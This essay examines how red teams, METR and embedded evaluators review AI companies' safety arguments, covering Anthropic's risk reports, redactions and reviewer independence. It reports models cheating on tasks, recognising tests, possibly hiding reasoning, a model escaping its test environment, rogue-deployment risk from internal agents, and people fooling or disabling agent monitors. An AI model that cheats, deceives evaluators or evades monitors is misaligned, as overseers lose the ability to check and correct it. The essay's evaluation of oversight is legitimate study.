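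To credit the red team with a change, an outsider would need to see a plan from before the review, the team's objection, and a later plan that differs on the disputed point. It would also help to have evidence that the change wouldn't have happened anyway, for example that the researchers in charge had argued against it.

Anthropic publishes some of the information this comparison needs. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and the company keeps old versions online. So far, these versions show little about the red team's influence. Anthropic revised the roadmap in April 2026 because it had already achieved two of the goals. There would be stronger evidence of influence if the company replaced an alignment goal soon after an internal review had criticised that goal.

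A record of many objections would be better evidence of a red team's influence than one striking example. Suppose the team argues against 10 of 20 projects and supports the other 10. If the company ends 5 of the projects the team opposed within a year, and 4 of those it supported, the difference is weak evidence of influence. Even a larger difference could arise because the team is good at spotting projects that are about to fail.

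The most convincing evidence of a red team's influence would be a decision that went against the company's commercial interests. Hubinger said in 2024 that model organisms could help make the case for pausing AI development if nobody could show that more advanced systems were safe. Anthropic has kept some models from general release, including one that escaped its test environment and emailed a researcher, but an incident like that would worry a company even without a red team. If Anthropic delayed a profitable model because of an experiment by the team, without pressure from a public incident, the delay would be hard to explain without giving the team some of the credit.

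### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also review safety decisions internally. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff examines reports on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework gives a similar role to internal councils, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence.

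These groups do roughly what the stress-testing team does when it reviews a report, but they are more like advisory committees than a team with a standing mandate to prove the company's approach wrong. Both companies also employ researchers who test their models and look for weaknesses in safety methods, so they may get much of the same criticism without making a single team responsible for it.

Published internal reviews that disagree with parts of the company's argument are harder to find. When Anthropic released its pilot report in October 2025, Bowman and colleagues didn't know of any other leading developer that had published a complete argument of that kind. In August 2026 The Next Web wrote that no rival had disclosed anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. This may mean that internal critics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have less influence, or only that their companies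 publish less of what they write.

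## What outside reviewers of AI companies' safety arguments found in 2025 and 2026

METR publishes its disagreements with companies one by one, so outsiders can see more of what its criticism changed than they can with most internal reviews. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk five times. It agreed each time that the risk was low but grew more critical of the evidence. It also reported on AI agents at four companies and estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up.

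### A checklist and one interview

METR's first review, in October 2025, covered Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic relied on three general claims: that the model was unreliable on long, complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. All three depended partly on facts that only Anthropic's staff could know.

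To establish those facts, METR used an assurance checklist similar to the one in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. The company confirms or declines to confirm each assumption on the checklist and gives a short explanation. One assumption was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests. Another was that Anthropic hadn't penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of bad intentions. A model that is penalised for such passages may learn to leave them out and misbehave anyway.

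Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is the clearest example in METR's reviews of an outsider's question leading to a factual correction. A reader of the public report might have suspected the problem, but only Anthropic could check how it had trained the model.

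The correction doesn't seem to have ended the problem. According to Mowshowitz, the failures Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report include exposing models' reasoning to a good deal of grading pressure.

METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's checklist answers, to check whether the answers matched what employees believed. Such interviews are a good way to catch a company that is mistaken or hiding something. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, who said nothing substantially inconsistent with the answers.

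One interview is very little evidence. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew something that contradicted the checklist, an interview with one randomly chosen employee would miss it 90% of the time, and interviews with 15 would miss it about 21% of the time. Volunteers aren't a random sample, since someone with an awkward story might be especially keen or especially reluctant to come forward.

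An early version of METR's review raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version raised 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new, so more than half of the original issues no longer appeared. The count doesn't show whether Anthropic found better evidence, made weaker claims or changed the reviewers' minds, though the correction about training pressure shows that at least some of the changes were substantive.

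Three significant issues remained. METR thought Opus 4 might be able to pursue bad goals without writing anything about them. It also thought the model might behave well in tests because it recognised them, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Anthropic also hadn't explained how it decided that some kinds of sabotage were too complex for the model. METR still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because Opus 4's abilities were limited and earlier models hadn't caused such problems.

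### The Opus 4.6 review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR received Anthropic's draft on 11 February 2026, asked more than two dozen questions and sent back a draft of its review two weeks later. Anthropic shared a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed the two versions separately and recommends its review of the first, because it describes the argument as Anthropic originally made it. Together, the two reviews give outsiders a clearer record of what changed than most other reviews do.

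METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its first major objection was that Anthropic's tests for bad goals used artificial scenarios, which the model could probably recognise. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and 5 in which Opus 4.5 did, though it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. METR was left uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the tests, but it mostly or fully accepted the other three main claims.

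The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. Anthropic relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could make Opus 4.6 a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. The follow-up may have cleared up a misunderstanding, but METR pointed out that it may also have put pressure on them, since they were the ones who had given worrying answers.

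Anthropic had published the original answers in another document, so any careful reader could have made this criticism without private access. Even zero out of 16 would be weak evidence, because staff opinion is a poor substitute for testing the model and because, if the 16 were a random sample, that result would be compatible with about one in six of the wider staff thinking the opposite.

Anthropic's answers to some of METR's questions removed a worry. When METR asked whether Opus 4.6 reasoned openly about cheating on impossible tasks, Anthropic replied privately that it generally did. Anthropic also told METR about flaws in an experiment on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 had probably done worse at this than Anthropic had reported. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that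 Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. The first significant issue was that Anthropic had mostly considered how a model might learn bad goals from reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for successful behaviour, and had neglected other stages of training. The second was that Anthropic hadn't said clearly enough which capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR kept its objection about evaluation awareness, which would have taken new experiments to answer. Anthropic had less than a week between receiving METR's draft and sharing the revised report.

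### The right conclusion on inadequate evidence

In May 2026 METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's reporting, which argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR accepted this conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

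Anthropic had again used a survey of staff. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse, and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a no, which someone who saw only the summary couldn't have noticed.

The miscount was a small error in a survey that METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk. METR's objection to the structure of the argument matters more. Anthropic had concentrated on AI fully automating research, but AI could contribute to the same danger by greatly speeding up research well before it replaced researchers. Even a perfect survey about full automation wouldn't have answered this objection.

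METR updated its review to account for changes Anthropic had prepared. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still finds that the report doesn't adequately support its own conclusion.

METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. Similarly, METR said in March that it was more confident because people had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

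A reviewer can reasonably use all the available evidence, but this kind isn't available before a model's release, when the company has to decide whether to go ahead, and it is never available for a model used only internally. Anyone who hears only that METR agreed with Anthropic could also easily think that METR found Anthropic's argument convincing, when in May it had found the argument inadequate and reached the same conclusion on other grounds.

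### Agents at four companies

METR's report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also came out in May. METR assessed how likely AI agents inside these companies were to start a rogue deployment, in which they would keep running without the company's knowledge or control. The assessment covered mid-February to mid-March 2026. According to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement, the companies let METR test internal models and read their reasoning.

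According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the main finding was that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it highly robust. METR left out more indirect ways AI might undermine human control, so the report gives no reassurance about those.

A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to get past the monitors.

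That conclusion seems to hold only if a model has to plan in writing, where monitors can see the plans. If training has taught the model to leave some of its reasoning out of what it writes, monitors will see less than METR's argument requires. METR's checklist question about training pressure was therefore relevant beyond the pilot report.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions a similar exercise at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks there and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

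### The misalignment review of October 2026

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from very low to low in its August 2026 risk report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company kept its rating for automated research at low but sounded less sure of it, partly because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section for METR. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less credit to safeguards or to training meant to make the models behave well. If they are right, the case for low risk will get weaker as the models improve, unless the safeguards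 improve too.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If those methods would give a reassuring result whether the risk was high or low, that result is as uninformative as an objection from someone appointed to object.

The confidential internal version also included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. METR's review was fairly quick, but these examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

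### Had research doubled in speed?

METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came closest to contradicting Anthropic. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how the public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed in describing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private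 data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The sentence was technically true, because 1.97 is less than 2, so a reviewer who looked only for false statements would have let it pass. To make the criticism, a reviewer had to know the number and ask what impression the sentence would give people who didn't.

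METR gave its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and holding about 15 interviews, up from one in 2025. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

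The range is wide because this is hard to measure. METR's main analysis, which used an index combining many benchmark scores, found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later improvement look bigger than it was.

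The causes were even harder to identify. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but was very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR gave these answers little weight, which seems right, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

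Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the finding matters because most information about AI and its risks comes from the companies themselves. Readers still have to take much of the finding on trust, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Publishing everything wouldn't have settled the matter, since, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

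### What private access revealed

The table lists findings that depended on something METR saw or learned in private.

| METR's work | What a public reader couldn't have found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Training may have put more than negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning | Anthropic revised parts of its report |
| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | An experiment on hidden side tasks had flaws, and the model had probably scored lower than reported | METR worried slightly less about the model and slightly more about other experiments |
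| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | A scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of them | Anthropic did a basic human check, which removed much of METR's doubt |
| Monitoring exercise, 2026 | A person could disable or fool Anthropic's monitors with modest effort | METR judged that current models would still find this very hard |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Unpublished examples suggested weaker monitoring than the public evidence did | METR lowered its opinion of the monitoring |
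| Automated research review, November 2026 | Anthropic thought its research might already be more than twice as fast | METR suggested wording that would have told readers more |

Most of these findings are facts about how Anthropic trained, tested or monitored its models. METR's broader criticisms depended less on private access. Anyone could have pointed out that a survey of 16 people is a weak basis for a claim about safety, or that AI might speed up research long before it replaces researchers. A closed group that can't bring in a reviewer could still get broader criticism like this by publishing its argument without the sensitive evidence.

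Access sometimes reassured METR. Two of the findings in the table made it less worried about at least one thing, and so did Anthropic's private reply about cheating.

METR agreed all five times, but this doesn't show whether it is a strict reviewer or a lenient one, since both would have agreed if the risk really was low each time. Its criticisms are better evidence, because a reviewer that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have said in May that the company's evidence was inadequate, or to have repeated the point more strongly in October.

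### Risk claims and research agendas

METR evaluates claims about risk, but seldom the choice of research direction. It considered whether Opus 4.6 was likely to cause a catastrophe, but didn't try to determine whether Anthropic's safety research would work on far more powerful systems, or whether the same people would do more good working on something else. MIRI's reviewers in 2016 spent much of their time on questions like these.

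Some of METR's recommendations affect research. In 2025 it advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on models' written reasoning, and Anthropic proposed steps to do so. In 2026 it suggested training a model to conceal its reasoning, to learn how well it can do so. It also suggested setting aside some alignment tests that nobody may use to improve a model, so that a good score would be stronger evidence of alignment. But a company could follow all this advice without changing its research agenda.

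For the November assessment, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, which would have come closer to reviewing a research agenda. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The figures would have shown a good deal about the company's priorities, but not whether its safety research was any good.

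The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that outsiders are ready to verify even the narrower claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control.

If experts can't agree on how to test today's models for danger, they will find it even harder to judge whether a line of research will make future models safe. But reviewing Anthropic's research agenda would require less secret information than reviewing its risk reports. Anthropic publishes its safety goals and much of its research, so an outsider could argue that it is working on the wrong problems without seeing training records or unpublished incidents. The outsider could start that review without signing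 a confidentiality agreement, whereas a reviewer of a group as closed as MIRI was after 2018 would have needed inside access.

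## Who controls what outside reviewers may see and publish

Reviewers who need to see private evidence usually have to accept the company's conditions first. METR did its 2025 review under a contract that let Anthropic block publication. By October 2026, Anthropic was giving six METR staff much the same access as its own employees and had given up its veto over their findings. Anthropic can still remove evidence from what they publish, and in a METR assessment that November it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

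Redacting a review usually does less harm than blocking it, as long as reviewers may disclose the redaction. Readers who know that evidence is missing can trust the conclusion less, but they can't adjust for a blocked review they never hear about.

### The terms compared

The table covers METR's main arrangements and those of Accenture, a consulting company working inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation working inside OpenAI. METR is funded by donations and refuses money from AI companies, but it accepts access and free tokens from them. Tokens are the units in which these companies measure and sell the use of their models.

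| Arrangement | Who picked the reviewer | Payment | Access | Can the company redact? | Can it veto? | Can the reviewer disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot review, October 2025 | Anthropic | No cash | Unredacted report, some internal material, answers from staff | Yes | Yes | METR disclosed that it couldn't publish some answers |
| METR's four-company report, May 2026 | METR organised it, and the companies agreed to take part | No cash | Best internal models, their reasoning and other private evidence | Yes, private evidence | No | Yes |
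| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic | No cash | Internal version of the risk report | Yes, but it removed nothing | Yes, but it didn't | There were none |
| METR's assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Anthropic | Free tokens | Internal data and interviews | Yes, anything non-public | Not over the main conclusions | Yes |
| METR staff inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Anthropic | No cash | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Yes, in set categories | No | Yes, under METR's general terms |
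| Accenture inside Anthropic, announced September 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic pays | Comparable to an employee's | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, announced November 2026 | OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models, training records and staff | It may request redactions | Only over unconfirmed accounts from staff | Yes |

No regulator or independent fund assigned the reviewer in any of these cases, unlike in the trial with Indian factory auditors. Even METR's four-company report covered only companies willing to take part.

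### From Anthropic's redactions to METR's own text

METR's 2025 contract was a nondisclosure agreement with publication review. But the redactions METR discussed most were in Anthropic's own report. Anthropic showed METR the text before and after the cuts and asked it to comment publicly on them. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its reasons were good, whether it had weighed them fairly against the public's interest in transparency, and whether the cuts affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

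The cuts were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filtered data and trained its models, how the models differed between generations, and the status of internal research. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, so METR could assure readers that nothing was missing elsewhere.

METR considered only a few of the cuts material to its assessment. One removed an estimate of the increase in effective computing power Anthropic had used to train Opus 4. METR agreed that the number should stay private but asked Anthropic to summarise what it had cut. Readers of the final report learned that METR had seen an estimate, which is better than an unexplained gap, but they still couldn't tell whether the number was large or small.

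METR also published its checklist of questions without Anthropic's answers. Readers could judge whether METR had asked the right questions, but had to trust METR on whether the answers were good enough.

METR (2026) used the same four criteria to judge Anthropic's redactions to the Opus 4.6 report that March. In May, however, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave private evidence out of its report. A reviewer can reasonably decline to do so, but readers then lose the only independent opinion available to them.

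METR had more freedom with the four-company report. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could disclose. The companies had no editorial control, according to the announcement that backlist reposted. METR sent them a draft as notice, without asking for approval. It also told readers that it had noted in the report any redacted information that was important to its conclusions.

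However, the companies could leave the exercise quietly, so one that disliked its private results could have avoided appearing in the public report.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's misalignment review in October 2026, but it let METR publish without redactions. METR called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate in the review, so a company that habitually blocked criticism would probably have blocked it. A veto can still influence a reviewer who expects the company to read every sentence before release, even if the company never uses it.

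METR published its general terms that month. It wants the right to tell readers whether a company has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. This right became important in November, when Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it included a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they covered. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, published the same day, METR described every redaction important to its conclusions.

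Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, but the evidence that would worry the public most, such as a new technique that makes AI research much faster, is often also what competitors would most like to have. A company can therefore redact for purely commercial reasons and still make its situation look safer than it is.

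Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reviewer finds ten important pieces of evidence, five worrying and five reassuring. The company redacts six, including all five worrying ones, so readers see only four reassuring pieces. If the company chose what to redact by commercial value, and that value had nothing to do with how worrying the evidence was, the chance of this result would be only about 2%. If worrying evidence is also the most valuable to competitors, the result could easily happen without any wish to mislead.

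A reviewer could correct much of this by saying whether each redacted item raised or lowered its estimate of the risk. That would reveal far less to a competitor than the evidence itself.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The following month Anthropic announced that it had begun doing so with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

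The headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) adds that the company won't be able to silence the six evaluators. This is true of their conclusions but less clearly true of their evidence, because Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information and decides what belongs in them. If METR thinks a monitor's failure is a safety finding and Anthropic thinks it is a security secret, Anthropic's view prevails. The two could avoid this by agreeing on an outsider who may see the disputed passage and decide whether it should be redacted.

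Set categories of redactable information, if narrow, are still better than a right to redact anything non-public. A reviewer can then work out in advance which findings it will be able to publish, and object to the terms before doing the work.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators inside the company can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and talk directly to employees. This makes them more likely to notice something that a risk report leaves out, such as the missing bioweapon filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

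On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that access doesn't make up for a lack of expertise. She also said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If so, even an expert rival evaluator couldn't repeat METR's tests without similar access.

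Anthropic also says, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The second condition looks rather loose in the case of Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, and that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

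Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but it also helps other businesses adopt AI and could lose work if a finding discouraged those businesses. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which gives both a reason to want the partnership to last.

Anthropic says that the funding should come from a shared pool or from governments, and that it is paying directly because neither exists yet. It also says there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. By 15 December 2026, it aims to propose how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. The proposal could give the public something specific to hold Anthropic to, though it won't change who pays Accenture.

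### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give embedded evaluators employee-level access too. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the access falls short of Altman's pledge. He also reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI didn't mention the pledge and presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

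OpenAI gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers have, depending on what each assessment needs. This is a sensible way to protect secrets if everyone knows those needs in advance. But unlike an employee, an assessor whose access covers a single question may notice something odd in one project and have to ask permission, and explain why, before looking at another.

In its first assessment, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it can't use the assessment to search other runs. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle to a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

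Goodfire's role is harder to describe as outside review. Its researchers will study what happens inside OpenAI's models and help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. That refusal shows some independence, but the possibility of another offer gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

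Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. One will cover training incentives, and the other will cover evaluations, internal use and whether monitors would detect misbehaviour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them. It has also promised to list the questions it couldn't answer, which should help readers who would otherwise assume that Apollo had found no problems there.

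### What employees may tell reviewers

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

There is a good case for this rule, because employees can be wrong and a published rumour could damage the company or expose the person who passed it on. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor for a week, and Apollo can't access the logs that would prove it. If OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, readers would learn only that it had declined to confirm something. That refusal would be informative if OpenAI normally confirms harmless facts, but readers could infer almost nothing from it if OpenAI refuses most requests as a matter of policy.

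Employees also have to know what they are allowed to say. In early October 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three researchers. The company said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the three worked on safety and allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation.

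The accusation doesn't show whether the information was dangerous, harmless or something the public needed to know. No company could protect its models if every employee decided which secrets to share. But outside reviewers often learn most from people who volunteer something nobody asked about. Even a justified dismissal could make colleagues more cautious in conversations the company has approved.

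For its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Such a question would be more useful if the company promised its staff in writing that it would not punish them for discussing specified subjects with a reviewer.

### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. Its most serious charge concerns social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

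Gyges also doubts METR's financial independence, because free tokens can be worth millions of dollars even if nobody sells them. METR has a less direct link to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation METR grew out of, and later a programme at the research organisation RAND that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that this money was always meant for METR but can't prove it.

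METR has written that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. It also has other sources of money. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026, so METR could probably manage without any one company's tokens. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for the November assessment and used its free tokens mostly to analyse data.

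A friendship can still influence a review after it is disclosed, but readers can allow for this by treating METR rather like the friendly reviewer in the worked example. METR's repeated complaints about Anthropic's evidence count in METR's favour, though they don't show what a reviewer without the friendship would have said.

Gyges also objects that METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took about 27 person-weeks, or half a person-year, roughly what the Skipjack panel had for a single cipher. That is enough time to study one question carefully, but far too little to watch a whole company. METR staff have argued that companies' reluctance to share access was a bigger obstacle than METR's size. Anthropic has since become more willing to share, so METR's size may now matter more.

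The hardest objection to answer is that outside reviewers lack authority. Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR can't punish Anthropic for breaking the rules. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but a bank can't tell its examiners to leave, and governments can punish banks that break the rules. Anthropic had already dropped METR's check of how it divided its computing power before METR could finish. METR also acknowledged in 2025 that its methods wouldn't work well against a company that tried to game the review.

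Anthropic replies that evaluators make its accountability easier to verify, while it remains responsible for safety. This is a more modest claim than the comparison with banks suggests. If a meaningful check must be able to stop Anthropic, Gyges is right that METR isn't one. But METR has several times revealed things Anthropic would otherwise have kept to itself, which is enough if a check only has to disclose. A contract could make that role more secure by letting METR announce, without asking permission, when and why it loses access.

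### Should the evidence be public?

Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, cares less about who the reviewers are than whether other scientists can see their evidence. She argues that, since there are no settled methods for measuring the danger, readers shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions, even if they may have to trust that evaluators aren't lying.

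Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the evidence. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they seldom share privately because of legal and social obstacles. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from moving quickly, could join the debate. And everyone could judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

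Companies cite misuse and competition as reasons to limit disclosure. Anthropic gives details of computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. As an alternative, it proposes giving evaluators deep access and having them publish as much evidence as they safely can, along with their reasoned conclusions.

The companies also worry about private access, because reviewers can leak secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR still had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

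Cotra accepts that complete openness isn't possible. She cites METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, for which METR published its methods but not its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. The November assessment fell well short of that standard.

Private expert judgment works best when experts agree on how to interpret the evidence, but METR was often unsure how to interpret what Anthropic redacted in November. This supports Cotra's view, because other scientists could have helped most with the evidence METR was least sure about. Anthropic may still have been right to redact it, since an ambiguous number can be valuable to a competitor.

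The two sides may be able to agree on some kinds of evidence. Cotra particularly wants companies to share how they train models to behave well and how they monitor them. Publishing how often a monitor misses staged misbehaviour would do little to help competitors build a more powerful model. But a company could reasonably keep the details of how to fool that monitor private until it has fixed the weakness.

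### Testing specific claims

Apollo's plan at OpenAI partly answers Cotra's complaint that companies' claims about risk are too vague to check. Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developers' intentions:

1. Training didn't reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming don't bring it out.
3. Models haven't attempted it while working inside OpenAI.
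4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

A reviewer can find evidence against each of these claims. For example, a single training task that rewarded a model for deceiving its monitors would count against the first, and a person who can't see OpenAI's data could still understand why. Apollo's conclusions should therefore be easier to criticise than a general verdict that risk is low.

The claims are harder to confirm than to refute. Evaluation awareness could make the second claim look true when it isn't, and a search of internal records can find only attempts that left a trace. The fourth claim is especially important because a failure there would weaken the evidence for the third. Cotra had argued in September that investigators should form their own hypotheses and look for many kinds of evidence, instead of mainly trying to prove or disprove a company's safety argument. Apollo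 could do some of this if it has time left after examining the four claims and OpenAI lets it follow up on what it finds.

All four claims could be true even if OpenAI's safety researchers were working on the wrong problem. An assessor that concluded they were would need a contract that allowed it to say so.
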